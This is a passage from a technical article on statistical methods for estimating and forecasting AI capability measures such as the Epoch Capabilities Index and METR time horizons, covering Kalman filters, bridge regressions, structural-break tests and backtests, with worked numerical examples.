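where b is the latest growth per period, k is a whole number of periods and φ is again between zero and one. (The full method replaces y(T) and b with smoothed estimates.) The sum in brackets can never exceed φ / (1 − φ), so the forecast eventually levels off. At 15 points a year, b is 1.25 points a month. Over two years, the undamped trend adds 30 points, a φ of 0.98 per month gives 23.5 and a φ of 0.9 gives 10.4. With a φ of 0.9, the frontier could never gain more than 11.25 points in total.

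Few forecasters expect AI progress to stop that soon. A better version for AI lets growth fade to the long-run rate instead of to zero:

ŷ(T + k) = y(T) + g_L · k + (φ + φ² + … + φ^k) · (b − g_L)

A damped trend treats the recent speed-up as partly temporary, as Pritchett and Summers would, but keeps most of it in forecasts for the next few months. It still needs a value for φ, which sets how quickly the speed-up fades, and a frontier series with 13 records in two years contains little information about that.

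### The Kalman filter

All of these methods give a single number, but the estimate should also become less certain as the gap gets longer. A *state-space model* provides for this by separating the true level of the frontier, which nobody sees, from the measurements. A simple monthly version is

x(t) = x(t − 1) + g + u(t)

y(t) = x(t) + e(t)

where x is the true level, g is its average monthly growth, u is random variation in progress with variance q, and e is measurement error with variance r. The *Kalman filter*, which Rudolf Kalman published in 1960, estimates x one month at a time. It keeps a running estimate m and a variance P that describes how uncertain m is. Each month has two steps.

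In the prediction step, the filter adds a month of growth to the estimate and a month of uncertainty to the variance:

m⁻ = m + g and P⁻ = P + q

In the update step, it moves the estimate towards the new measurement:

K = P⁻ / (P⁻ + r), m = m⁻ + K · (y − m⁻) and P = (1 − K) · P⁻

K is the weight on the new measurement. It is close to one when the old estimate is uncertain or the measurement is precise, and close to zero in the opposite case. When no measurement arrives, the filter skips the update, so the prediction becomes the new estimate and its variance keeps growing by q each month.

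Suppose the ECI estimate is 160 with a variance of 1, growth is 1.25 points a month, q is 0.25 and r is 2.25. After four months without data, the estimate is 165 and the variance is 2. If a score of 168 arrives in the fifth month, the prediction for that month is 166.25 with a variance of 2.25, so K is 0.5 and the new estimate is about 167.1. If a score had arrived in the first month, K would have been only 0.36, because the filter gives a new measurement less weight after a shorter gap.

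In practice the growth rate is also uncertain, which adds roughly k² · V to the variance after k months, where V is the variance of the monthly rate. Epoch's 90% confidence interval for the rate since 2024 is 13 to 18 points a year, so V is about 0.016. After four months this adds 0.26 to the variance, much less than the 1.0 from random variation in progress. After two years it adds 9.2, more than the 6.0 from random variation. The main uncertainty is therefore about the current level in a short gap and the growth rate in a long one. A fuller model also lets the growth rate drift from month to month, which widens the range further.

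The simpler methods are special cases of this model. Without measurement error, the filter carries the last value forward if there is no growth and extends average growth if g is constant. With a related method called a smoother, a forecaster can also use later data to revise earlier estimates, and the model then fills gaps much as interpolation does.

Skipping the update is correct only if the value is missing at random. If the model was too strong for the test, the forecaster should include the lower limit as a censored observation instead.

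### A test on the Epoch Capabilities Index

We can test the methods by hiding known data. Suppose a forecaster has no ECI scores after GPT-5.5 Pro, which OpenAI released on April 23, 2026, and wants to estimate the frontier score on September 3, when OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra. The gap is 133 days, or 0.364 years. GPT-5.5 Pro scores 161.7 in Epoch's table of September 1.

- Carrying forward gives 161.7.
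- Average growth since GPT-4, at 11.4 points a year, gives 161.7 + 4.2 = 165.9.
- Growth at the faster rate since April 2024, about 15 points a year, gives 161.7 + 5.5 = 167.2.

Epoch reported a score of 167 for GPT-6 Astra. The faster rate came closest. The comparison is fair because Epoch estimated that rate from data ending in December 2025. A damped version with a φ of 0.9 per month would have given 165.9, the same as the long-run average.

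The forecaster could also have started from a fitted line instead of the last score. A line through the 12 record-setting reasoning models up to GPT-5.5 Pro rises by 14 points a year but reaches only 165.1 on September 3, because GPT-5.5 Pro scored about 1.7 points above the line. Epoch AI's line, which also includes Claude Fable 5 from June, gives 165.3, with a 90% prediction interval of 162.0 to 170.8. All the estimates except the carried-forward one fall inside that interval. The interval widens from 8.0 points at the last record in June to 8.8 in September and 10.1 by January 2027, but these widths assume that the same straight line continues to apply.

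One success proves little, but the same table can be used for four earlier trials of similar length. In the table below, "long-run growth" is the average rate from GPT-4 to the last known record, and "past year's growth" is the gain over the 12 months before that record.

| Last score known | Forecast date | Carried forward | Long-run growth | Past year's growth | Actual frontier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
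| o1 | April 16, 2025 | 142.7 | 145.7 | 148.1 | 147.1 |
| o3 | August 7, 2025 | 147.1 | 150.1 | 153.1 | 150.0 |
| GPT-5 | December 11, 2025 | 150.0 | 153.4 | 156.9 | 155.1 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | April 23, 2026 | 155.1 | 158.9 | 161.8 | 161.7 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | September 3, 2026 | 161.7 | 165.9 | 167.0 | 167 |

Carrying the last value forward misses by 4.9 points on average, or about four months of progress, as expected with four-month gaps. Long-run growth misses by an average of 1.4 points, and the past year's growth by 1.2. The long-run forecast was too low in four of the five trials. The forecast from the past year's growth was clearly too high in the first three, when the previous 12 months included the sudden gains from the first reasoning models, and almost exact in the last two. A forecast halfway between the two misses by only 0.8 points on average. This gives some support to partial shrinking,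 even after a shift that has so far lasted, but five trials are far too few to establish how much to shrink. Every forecast date is also the date of a new record, which favours the methods that predict faster growth.

The trials are also easier than real forecasting because Epoch revises old scores as it adds benchmarks and models. GPT-5.5 Pro's score was initially 159, according to Tech Jacks Solutions' *Epoch AI Confirms GPT-5.5 Pro at ECI 159*. ProPakistani reported it as 160 after the release of Claude Fable 5 in June, and by September it was 161.7. A forecaster who started from 159 in the spring and added 15 points a year would have predicted 164.5 for September 3, instead of the 167.2 that the revised score gives. The 2.7-point revision is twice the difference between the estimates from long-run growth and the faster rate.

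Smaller differences between editions matter less. Using another edition's score of 161.3 for GPT-5.5 Pro changes the three estimates to 161.3, 165.5 and 166.8, but not their order of accuracy. A forecaster should still take the starting value, growth rate and final score from the same edition where possible, and otherwise treat a difference of a point or two as too small to show which method is more accurate.

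## Filling a gap from other measures

The methods in the previous section use only the measure's own history, so they give a strong new model the same estimate as a weak one released on the same day. But developers usually publish other benchmark results when they release a model, and a forecaster can use those scores to estimate a missing time horizon.

### Bridge models and nowcasting

A *bridge model* is a fitted relation that estimates a missing value of one measure from another measure that is available. The forecaster takes the models that have both values, fits

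y = a + b · x

by least squares, and then enters the x of the model that has no y. Here y is the base-2 logarithm of the time horizon and x is the ECI score, so b is the number of doublings per ECI point. A rule of thumb that Naam describes in *The Real World vs the Graphs* puts b at about one fifth, meaning that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. If one model has an 80% horizon of three hours and another scores 10 points higher, the estimate for the second is two doublings more, or 12 hours.

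Economists developed this technique because the national accounts arrive late. Statistical offices publish gross domestic product (GDP) by quarter, and the first US estimate usually comes out about a month after the quarter ends. Figures for industrial output, retail sales and employment appear every month, and business surveys appear even sooner. Economists use these to estimate GDP for the current quarter, a practice called *nowcasting*. The monthly series end on different dates, a problem Kenneth Wallis named the "ragged edge" in 1986. In a simple nowcast, the economist uses each series' past values to extend it to the end of the quarter, averages the three months and puts the result into an equation fitted to earlier quarters. If that equation were GDP growth = 0.3% + 0.4 · growth in industrial output, a 1% rise in industrial output would give a nowcast of 0.7% GDP growth.

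Domenico Giannone, Lucrezia Reichlin and David Small published a more elaborate version in 2008. They assumed that a few hidden factors drive many economic series and estimated those factors with the Kalman filter, which can handle the ragged edge. The ECI has a similar structure, with capability as its one hidden factor and benchmarks in place of the economic series.

AI forecasters have only a handful of models to fit instead of decades of quarterly data, and unlike economists, they may never get the official figure that would show whether their estimate was right. They also usually relate levels to levels, whereas economists mostly relate growth rates. Relating levels can mislead because any two series that rise steadily over time are strongly correlated, even if they are unrelated. The ECI frontier gains about 14 points a year, so at five points per doubling the bridge implies a doubling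 time of 130 days, almost the same as METR's estimate for 50% horizons since 2023. A bridge could therefore fit well just because both measures rise over time. It adds to the methods of the previous section only if models that are unusually strong for their date on one measure are also unusually strong on the other.

### Errors outside the fitted range

Forecasters most want a bridged estimate for the newest and strongest models, which are often stronger than any model used in the fit. An error in b affects the estimate more as the distance from the fitted models grows. The table starts from a model with a three-hour horizon and shows the estimate for stronger models.

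| ECI points per doubling | 5 points higher | 10 points higher | 20 points higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7.1 hours | 17 hours | 96 hours |
| 5 | 6 hours | 12 hours | 48 hours |
| 6 | 5.3 hours | 9.5 hours | 30 hours |

With ordinary least squares, the standard error of a predicted y is

s · √(1 + 1/n + (x − x̄)² / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²)

where s is the scatter of models around the line, n is the number of models in the fit and x̄ is their average score. The last term is the error in the slope. Suppose that eight models are spaced one ECI point apart and s is 0.4 doublings. For a new model in the middle of the group, the 95% prediction interval runs from about half the estimate to about twice the estimate. For a model 10 points above the middle, it runs from about 1/3.6 of the estimate to 3.6 times the estimate.

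The formula is based on a straight line. But Fithian found an easy stretch between two-minute and 30-minute tasks, so a bridge fitted to models with horizons of a few minutes will be too steep for models with horizons of many hours.

Errors in x have the opposite effect. If random error makes up a fifth of the variance in the observed ECI scores, least squares shrinks the slope by a fifth, so a true five points per doubling is estimated as 6.25. The estimate for a model 10 points above one with a three-hour horizon then falls from 12 hours to nine. Epoch AI has since moved the index to a Bayesian model, which gives better-justified uncertainty estimates, according to *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026). A forecaster can carry those estimates through to the bridged horizon.

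The choice of x also matters. In one edition of the index, GPT-6 Astra has 166 points and Claude Fable 5.1 has 164. But on a version that uses only software engineering benchmarks, Astra has 164 and Fable 5.1 has 167, as Jaeho Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. At five points per doubling on both versions, Astra's estimated horizon is about a third longer than Fable's with the general index and about a third shorter with the software index. METR's tasks are mostly software tasks, which is a reason to use the software index, but it includes fewer benchmarks, so its scores are probably noisier.

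### One scale for benchmarks that share few models

Few models have taken all the same tests, so the forecaster first has to turn a patchy set of benchmark results into one x per model. The model that Ho and colleagues call a Rosetta Stone, on which the ECI is based, does this with the equation

score(m, b) = σ(α_b · (C_m − D_b))

where C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, α_b sets how quickly scores on that benchmark rise with capability, and σ is the S-curve from METR's method.

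Suppose that models A and B share no test, but a third model, M, shares one test with each of them, and that α is 1 for both tests. On the first test, A scores 50% and M scores 73%. On the second, which is harder, M scores 27% and B scores 50%. Inverting the S-curve puts M one unit above A and B one unit above M, so B is two units above A. This estimate is distorted if M is unusually good or bad at either test. For example, if M were specially trained for the first test, B would look stronger relative to A than it is. With many connecting models, these errors partly cancel.

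Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, so about four fifths of the full table's 6,802 cells were empty. They left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks, and chose the model capabilities and the benchmark difficulties and slopes that best fit the known scores. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so to fix it they gave WinoGrande, an old test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of zero and a slope of one.

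The scale is least reliable at the top. Few models do well on the newest benchmarks, so most scores on them lie on the flat lower part of the S-curve, where benchmarks of very different difficulty would produce nearly the same score. Ho and colleagues suspect that their fit overestimates how hard these benchmarks are. If so, it would also overestimate the capability of a model that suddenly scores well on one of them.

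The August 2026 forum post *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* raises the more basic objection that benchmark scores may only rank models. A small difference in score could reflect a large difference in real capability, or the reverse. In the Rosetta Stone model, the distances between AI models do depend on the assumed shape of the S-curve, and another shape would stretch some parts of the scale and compress others. Comparing the scale with time horizons partly answers the objection, because if equal steps in C correspond to equal numbers of doublings in time horizon, the distances have some meaning outside the benchmarks. But this can only be checked where both measures exist.

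### From capability scores to time horizons

Ho and colleagues fitted a function that predicts the logarithm of the horizon from C, using about 60% of the models in METR's data, and tested it on the rest. It explained 85% of the variation. Single benchmarks usually did worse. Of the 38 benchmarks, 20 had fewer than five models in common with METR's data, and the other 18 explained a median of 62%. GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, reached 75%. FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems, reached 97%, but a high figure is easy to get with only about ten models. SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repairs, predicted horizons worse than guessing the average, though one might expect it to track METR's tasks closely.

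The fitted bridge is

horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 · C − 4.58)

The table applies it to six of their published scores. METR's values come from its January 2026 suite, but the fit used the older suite, so small differences mean little.

| Model | C | Bridged horizon | METR's horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.60 | 3.8 minutes | about 3.5 minutes |
| GPT-4o | 1.77 | 7 minutes | about 5 minutes |
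| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2.22 | 37 minutes | 60 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2.26 | 43 minutes | 101 minutes |
| o3 | 2.51 | 108 minutes | 121 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 181 minutes | 214 minutes |

The bridge reproduces the growth from GPT-4 to GPT-5 well but is much worse at telling similar models apart. It predicts a 16% gain from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, whereas METR measured 68%. Both models do better on METR's tasks than their general scores suggest, which fits the benchmark data, where Claude models tend to be strong at coding and weaker at tasks with images. A forecaster estimating the general level of the frontier can tolerate this, but it is a serious error in an estimate for a single missing model. METR measured 101 minutes for Claude Opus 4, more than double the bridge's estimate of 43.

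Ho and colleagues use the same bridge to make a long-range forecast. The frontier gained 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67), and at that rate it would reach about 4.4 by October 2028, three years after they wrote. They convert this score to a horizon of 17 weeks, with an interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. These appear to be weeks of 168 hours. Their formula gives about 1,900 hours for a score of 4.4, which is nearly a year of 40-hour weeks, so reading 17 weeks as four months of work would underestimate the forecast.

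The interval is also too narrow. Its top is 11.5 times its bottom, and uncertainty in the yearly gain alone produces a factor of 11.4. The interval therefore allows for almost no error in the bridge, even though the forecast extends it 1.75 units beyond GPT-5, the strongest model in the published list. If the bridge's slope were 10% lower beyond GPT-5, the projected horizon would fall by almost half.

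### An estimate for Claude Opus 4.6

In February 2026, a forecaster on a discussion forum tried to estimate the time horizons of two new models, Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, before METR published any. The forecaster added four recent benchmarks to the ECI data and refitted the scale on ten benchmarks that test difficult reasoning or multi-step work. The forecaster then used a regression to link this scale to time horizons, based on eight models released after o3 that METR had already measured. Stronger models got up to twice the weight of the weakest, on the theory that new models resemble recent ones. Limiting the fit to recent models also largely avoids the easy stretch that Fithian found.

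Each of the two new models had only three or four usable scores, and they shared only one test, Terminal-Bench 2.0, which involves work at a command line. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 65% on it and Opus 4.6 scored 63%. But Anthropic had also published a very high score for Opus 4.6 on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles that ranked as the hardest benchmark in the fit. Mainly because of that score, the estimate for Opus 4.6 was far above the 7.9 hours that the forecaster's Twitter followers had predicted on average. The estimate for GPT-5.3-Codex was close to their average prediction of 8.7 hours.

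The forecaster did not trust this result. Developers choose which scores to publish and have reason to choose flattering ones, so the missing scores are probably not missing at random. Anthropic's earlier models had also fallen slightly short of the bridge's predictions, and some of OpenAI's had exceeded them. The Rosetta Stone scores show the reverse pattern, so whether predictions for a developer's models are too high or too low depends on which benchmarks go into x. The forecaster instead guessed 8.7 hours for Opus 4.6 and 8.25 for GPT-5.3-Codex.

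Google then released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a long list of benchmark scores, including another very high one on ARC-AGI-2. When the scale was refitted, the estimated difficulty of ARC-AGI-2 fell and that of SWE-Bench Pro, a software test, rose. GPT-5.3-Codex had a score on SWE-Bench Pro and Opus 4.6 did not. GPT-5.3-Codex moved slightly ahead of Opus 4.6, and Gemini 3.1 Pro took a clear lead at 11 hours. GPT-5.3-Codex and Opus 4.6 had no new results, but their order changed because adding Gemini 3.1 Pro altered the estimated difficulty of the tests that connected them.

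*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Timothy B. Lee, 2026) reports that METR later put Opus 4.6 at 12 hours, twice its value for GPT-5.2, the previous leader from two months earlier. The guess of 8.7 hours was too low by almost half a doubling, or about two months of progress at a doubling time of 131 days. Extending the GPT-5.2 value by two months at that rate gives about eight hours. The forecaster's discount therefore brought the estimate back to roughly what the trend alone predicted, removing the effect of evidence that had correctly suggested a higher value.

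This episode is weak evidence that the forecaster should have trusted the bridge, because the signal came from an ARC-AGI-2 score whose weight fell sharply within days. METR's value is also a poor basis for judging the estimates, since its interval of five to 66 hours contains all of them. Lee quotes METR's David Rein as calling the measurement "extremely noisy".

### Todd's estimate from the AECI

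By late 2026, forecasters had a longer gap to fill. Naam reports that Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's internal index, the AECI, to estimate that the most powerful available models could complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours on their own.

A horizon of 30 to 40 hours is most plausible as a 50% horizon. METR's value for Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours at 50% and about four hours at 80%. Going from 16 hours to between 30 and 40 takes roughly one doubling, or 4.5 to 6.6 index points. Starting from four hours, it would take about 15 points, which is a year of progress at the usual rate.

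At five points per doubling, a gain of 5.5 points raises a starting value of 16 hours to 34 hours. Using four or six points per doubling instead gives 41 or 30 hours, so the slope matters little over such a short distance. The starting value matters far more, because METR's interval for Mythos Preview runs from 8.5 to 55 hours, which the same gain would turn into 18 to 118 hours. A range of 30 to 40 hours is much too precise if it depends on that measurement.

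Using the AECI also assumes that an AECI point represents as much progress as an ECI point, because the five-point rule comes from ECI scores. The AECI has risen faster since October 2025. If part of that rise came from skills that METR's tasks don't test, each point would correspond to fewer doublings of the horizon than before, and the rule would overestimate it.

### METR's update of November 2026

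Better measurements of the strongest models would reduce this problem, and METR's November 20 update adds longer tasks for that purpose. Kinniment and colleagues conclude that capabilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. Their appendices cover task difficulty estimates, time horizon diagnostics and the modelling of another measure, the MCI. Mixing the new horizons with values from the January suite without adjustment could distort a refitted bridge, because the change of suite may have altered the slope again.

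The update also tests whether progress on benchmarks carries over to tasks that need judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. On tasks with checkable answers, some capabilities continued to grow exponentially, according to a Newsroom America article based on a report in MIT Technology Review. One explanation is that reinforcement learning is easiest to use where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and coding.

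Most benchmarks also have checkable answers, so an estimate of y from the ECI is more credible when y measures a similar kind of task. Epoch AI found a comparable gap between benchmark scores and practical performance when it gave six models real tasks from its own work. None of the models, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard it expects of employees (Hong 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*).

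### Bridged horizons and company data

Naam makes the strongest case that bridged horizons are misleading. He estimates an 80% horizon of 16 minutes from OpenAI's data and says the bridged horizon is 33 times as long, which implies about nine hours. For Google, he estimates nine minutes and says the bridged horizon is 41 times as long, or about six hours. Both bridged values are well below Todd's 30 to 40 hours. This makes sense if Todd's figure is a 50% horizon, because 80% horizons are usually four to six times shorter.

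Naam's figure for OpenAI is already generous. He raised it above what the company's own data imply, to allow for researchers who give agents ambiguous or impossible tasks and for faults in the agents' tools. He says the uncertainty in these adjustments doesn't change his overall conclusions much.

Part of the gap exists because a company's experts may work up to ten times faster than the people whose work METR timed. Dividing by ten leaves gaps of 3.3 and 4.1, or about two doublings. At a doubling time of 131 days, that is seven to nine months of progress. Ten is the top of the range, so the remaining gap is probably larger. METR's tasks are also cleaner than most research work.

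Defenders of the bridge can therefore reply that Naam's comparison doesn't test it. A bridge fitted to METR's horizons predicts METR's horizons, so only another METR measurement can show that it is wrong. Naam partly agrees, since he allows that the charts may be correct about benchmarks. He objects to inferring how much AI research a model can do from a horizon estimated with the bridge, and defenders who make this reply concede that objection.

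If the gap were constant, forecasters could correct for it by dividing every bridged horizon by 33. Naam's more important claim is that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon rose much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend implies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) allows a rough check because it gives agents' success rates on real research tasks in two ranges of length. The last two rows of the table come from fitting METR's S-curve through those two rates, treating the tasks as 2.8 and 5.7 hours long, the geometric midpoint of each range.

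| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon grew by 1.4 doublings in seven months, a doubling time of about five months, which is a little slower than METR's trend. The 80% horizon grew by less than 0.4 doublings, which would mean a doubling time of over a year and a half. So the gap is growing quickly at 80% and slowly, if at all, at 50%. The implied 80% horizon for October happens to match Naam's adjusted figure, but it is much less certain than the 50% horizon because it depends on extending the curve from tasks of several hours down to tasks of 15 minutes.

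We can also compare these figures with an estimate converted from the ECI. On OpenAI's internal version of the index, the company's frontier has gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). That is 9.6 points in seven months. At five points per doubling, the 80% horizon should have grown by 1.9 doublings, five times as much as the fitted curve shows. Either a one-point gain on the index corresponds to a much smaller gain in reliability in real research than on METR's tasks, or the company's data understate the progress.

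Success rates may well understate how much the models have improved. OpenAI warns that its staff may have changed which tasks they give to agents as the models improved, according to the iXBT article. Success rates range from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. If agents did only these two kinds of work, and monitoring fell from half of their tasks to a quarter, the average success rate would drop from 52% to about 39% without any change in the models. Researchers who gave agents harder work each month would lower the average in the same way. Success rates could also overstate improvement if staff learned which tasks agents handle well and stopped assigning the rest.

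Forecasting research work would require a second bridge, with a company's own success rates as y, but there isn't enough public data for that yet. OpenAI has released less than a year of monthly figures, based on tasks its staff chose, and Google has published figures for only one period, so they can't be used to measure growth.

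## Telling a shift in the trend from noise

Every method of filling a gap needs a growth rate, and the right rate depends on whether the trend has shifted. Statistical tests for a shift compare how well the data fit with and without a change in the trend, to determine whether the change improves the fit by more than chance would.

### Jumps, bends and curves

Progress can speed up in several ways. If y is a model's score, t is the time in years and τ is the date of the change, the simplest versions are

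- a *jump in level*: y = a + b·t + c·D, where D is zero before τ and one afterwards
- a *change of slope*: y = a + b·t + c·max(0, t − τ)
- *steady curvature*: y = a + b·t + c·t², which has no τ because growth speeds up all the time

A one-off jump, a change in slope and an accelerating curve are hard to tell apart at first. Suppose the ECI frontier has been growing by 8 points a year and then gains 15 points in the next year. A one-off jump of 7 points would explain this, and so would a new slope of 15 points a year, or a curve that adds 7·t² to the old line. After another year, the total gain over the two years would be 23 points with the jump, 30 with the new slope and 44 with the curve. A real change can also combine these, for instance when a new training method brings an immediate gain and faster progress afterwards.

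### Testing a known date

The economist Gregory Chow published the standard test for a shift at a known date in 1960. The analyst fits one line to all the data, then separate lines to the data before and after the date, and compares the *residual sum of squares* (RSS), which adds up the squared distances between the points and the line:

F = [(RSS − RSS₁ − RSS₂) / k] / [(RSS₁ + RSS₂) / (n − 2k)]

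Here RSS comes from the single line, RSS₁ and RSS₂ come from the separate lines, n is the number of points, and k = 2 is the number of parameters per line. Separate lines always fit at least as well as one line, so the test checks whether F is larger than chance would usually make it.

The scores that Epoch AI published for December 2021 to December 2025 contain 17 frontier records, enough for a worked example. September 12, 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, is an obvious date to test. The single line has an RSS of 237, and the separate lines have RSSs of 123 and 10. F is (104 / 2) / (133 / 13), or 5.1. Without a shift, F would exceed 3.8 one time in 20, so the test rejects the single line. The separate lines rise by 8.3 points a year before the date and 13.5 afterwards, with a jump of 4.7 points between them.

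The Chow test assumes that the points scatter equally around both lines, but the variance around the earlier line is about ten times as large, partly because the older scores are so uncertain. GPT-4's interval, for example, runs from 114.6 to 132.7. The figure of one in 20 is therefore unreliable.

### Searching for the date

Analysts usually don't know the date of a shift in advance, so they try many dates and keep the one that fits best, which invalidates the ordinary critical value. If there is no shift and an analyst tests ten unrelated dates, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Tests of neighbouring dates use almost the same data, so the true figure is lower, but still far above 5%.

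In 1993, Donald Andrews calculated how large the biggest F from a search over possible break dates tends to be when nothing has changed. In large samples, if the search leaves out the first and last 15% of the data, the 5% critical value rises from 3.0 to about 5.9 when two parameters can change, and from 3.8 to about 8.7 when only one can. An F of 5.1 is therefore convincing if the analyst chose September 12, 2024 for independent reasons, but not if the analyst found the date by searching. In practice, most people who pick that date today have already seen the scores that followed it, so it is hard to tell whether their choice is independent.

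In 1998, Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron extended the method to several breaks at unknown dates. For each number of breaks, their procedure finds the dates that give the smallest total RSS. It then tests whether one more break is justified, using critical values that allow for the search. It also gives confidence intervals for the dates. But each segment needs enough points to fit a line, so 17 records leave room for one break or perhaps two.

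The *Bayesian information criterion* (BIC) is a simpler tool. It gives each model a score that rises with poor fit and with every extra parameter, and the lowest score wins:

BIC = n · ln(RSS / n) + k · ln(n)

In this formula, k counts all of the model's parameters. With 17 data points, each parameter adds 2.8 to the score, so it has to reduce the RSS by about 15% to be worth including. The AIC (Akaike information criterion) adds only 2 per parameter. BIC can also compare models that the Chow test cannot, such as a bend and a smooth curve. But it counts a break date as one ordinary parameter, and that penalty may be too small when a computer has tried thousands of dates.

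### The speed-up of April 2024

Epoch AI tested 5,000 candidate dates for a break in the trend of its 17 records, fitting two lines that had to meet at the break. The best fit put the break at April 8, 2024, with the slope rising from 8.3 points a year to 15.5. The BIC fell from 50.4 for one line to 47.0 for two, which corresponds to odds of 5.7 to one in favour of the break if both models were equally plausible beforehand. In 2,000 random resamplings of the records, the two-line model had the lower BIC about 80% of the time and the lower AIC 90% of the time. A similar analysis of METR's time horizons found a 40% acceleration in October 2024.

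Converting the published AIC values back into RSS gives an F of about 10 for the bend, slightly above Andrews's 8.7. His values are only a rough guide here because he assumed many observations and no steadily rising variable such as time.

The evidence that the trend changed is stronger than the evidence for how much it changed or when. Epoch AI's 90% interval is 1.3 to 3.1 for the ratio of the two slopes and March 2023 to August 2024 for the date of the break. Only six of the 17 records come before April 8, 2024, and four of those date from just over three months in the winter of 2021–22. Epoch AI says that leaving out the models from before 2023 would not change its conclusions substantially, but doing so would leave only two records before the break in the published table, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus.

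OpenAI's first reasoning models could have caused the shift, even though the interval for its date ends about three weeks before their release. Epoch AI's two lines have to meet, so they cannot represent a jump. If the frontier jumped in September 2024, the bend would have to come earlier for the second line to reach the later scores. The separate lines in the Chow test cross in October 2023, 11 months before the release, and they fit slightly better than the joined lines.

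The table compares four models of the same 17 records. The BIC values for one line and for the bend are from Epoch AI, and the other values come from refitting its scores.

| Model | Parameters | BIC | Estimate for September 3, 2026 | Estimate for the end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One line | 2 | 50.4 | 159.5 | 185 |
| Steady curve (t²) | 3 | 48.6 | 167.6 | 218 |
| Bend on April 8, 2024 | 4 | 47.0 | 166.6 | 203 |
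| Separate lines from September 12, 2024 | 4 | 46.3 | 164.3 | 196 |

GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, nine months after these data end. The single line's estimate would have been 7.5 points too low, which is further evidence of a speed-up. The other three would have been within three points, so this score barely helps to choose between them. Their estimates for the end of 2028 differ by up to 22 points, which is almost a year and a half of progress at 15 points a year.

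### Epoch's comparison of eight curves

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tests more shapes on more data. It uses four measures:

- the ECI, extended back to GPT-3.5 in March 2022
- the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, from the January 2026 suite
- a mathematics index that combines results on individual questions from several tests, including FrontierMath
- an index built from WeirdML V2, a benchmark in which models write code to solve unusual machine learning problems

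The study fitted eight curves to each measure, listed here from the slowest implied growth to the fastest.

| Curve | Formula or description |
|---|---|
| Single line | y = a + b·t |
| Reasoning split | separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models |
| Piecewise line | one line, or two with a break if BIC prefers it |
| Log-augmented line | y = a + t·(b + c·ln t) |
| Quadratic | y = a + b·t + c·t² |
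| Power law | y = a + b·(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 |
| Exponential | y = a + b·e^(c·t) |
| Hyperbola | y = a + b / (t₀ − t), which becomes infinite at t₀ |

METR's measure is already a logarithm, so the exponential curve there means that the doubling time keeps shrinking.

Epoch AI also prepared the data in four ways, because the choice of models can create or hide a speed-up. The first version used only models that set a record on release. The second used the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whether or not they set records. The third assigned each day the best score reached so far, and the fourth connected the records with straight lines instead of steps. Without such adjustments, a developer that splits one large advance into several small releases adds data points and can make progress look faster.

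Epoch AI compared the curves with an expanding-window backtest. It fitted each curve to the data up to a cutoff date, forecast all later observations, then added one observation to the fitted data and repeated. The first cutoff was January 2024 for time horizons, June 2024 for the ECI, September 2024 for the mathematics index and January 2025 for WeirdML. The main score was the root mean square error (the square root of the average squared miss) over the six months after each cutoff, a period Epoch AI chose before comparing the curves.

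The ECI records from the earlier analysis can illustrate one step of such a test. If the data ended with o1 in December 2024, the task would be to predict the next three records, which Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o3-pro set within six months. A single line fitted to the 11 records up to o1 gives scores that are too low by 3.6, 6.2 and 6.8 points, a root mean square error of 5.7. A line through the only two of those records set by reasoning models, o1-mini and o1, gives scores that are too high for all three, but its root mean square error is smaller, at 4.2.

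The reasoning split did best on the ECI, the time horizons and the mathematics index. On these measures, reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models. The speed-up appeared regardless of how Epoch AI prepared the data. Epoch AI also checked whether dropping a single observation, or a block of days, would change which curve did best. On individual measures, several of the accelerating curves did nearly as well as the best one, so Epoch AI concludes that progress sped up but does not settle on a growth rate.

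The WeirdML index showed no speed-up, and a single line did best. WeirdML gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers have not aimed recent reinforcement learning at such conditions, which would explain the difference. The index also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, too little to detect a moderate change. The other three measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers, so the speed-up may not extend to other kinds of work.

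Backtests are better evidence than a good fit to past data, because a flexible curve can match old points and still miss new ones. In this backtest, the analysts fitted the curves without the later scores, but they chose the curves in 2026, when they already knew that reasoning models had changed the field. A forecaster in mid-2024 could not have drawn a separate line for those models. The backtest also scores the same releases repeatedly as the window expands, so it provides less independent evidence than one would expect from the number of forecasts.

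### Can METR's data separate the growth paths?

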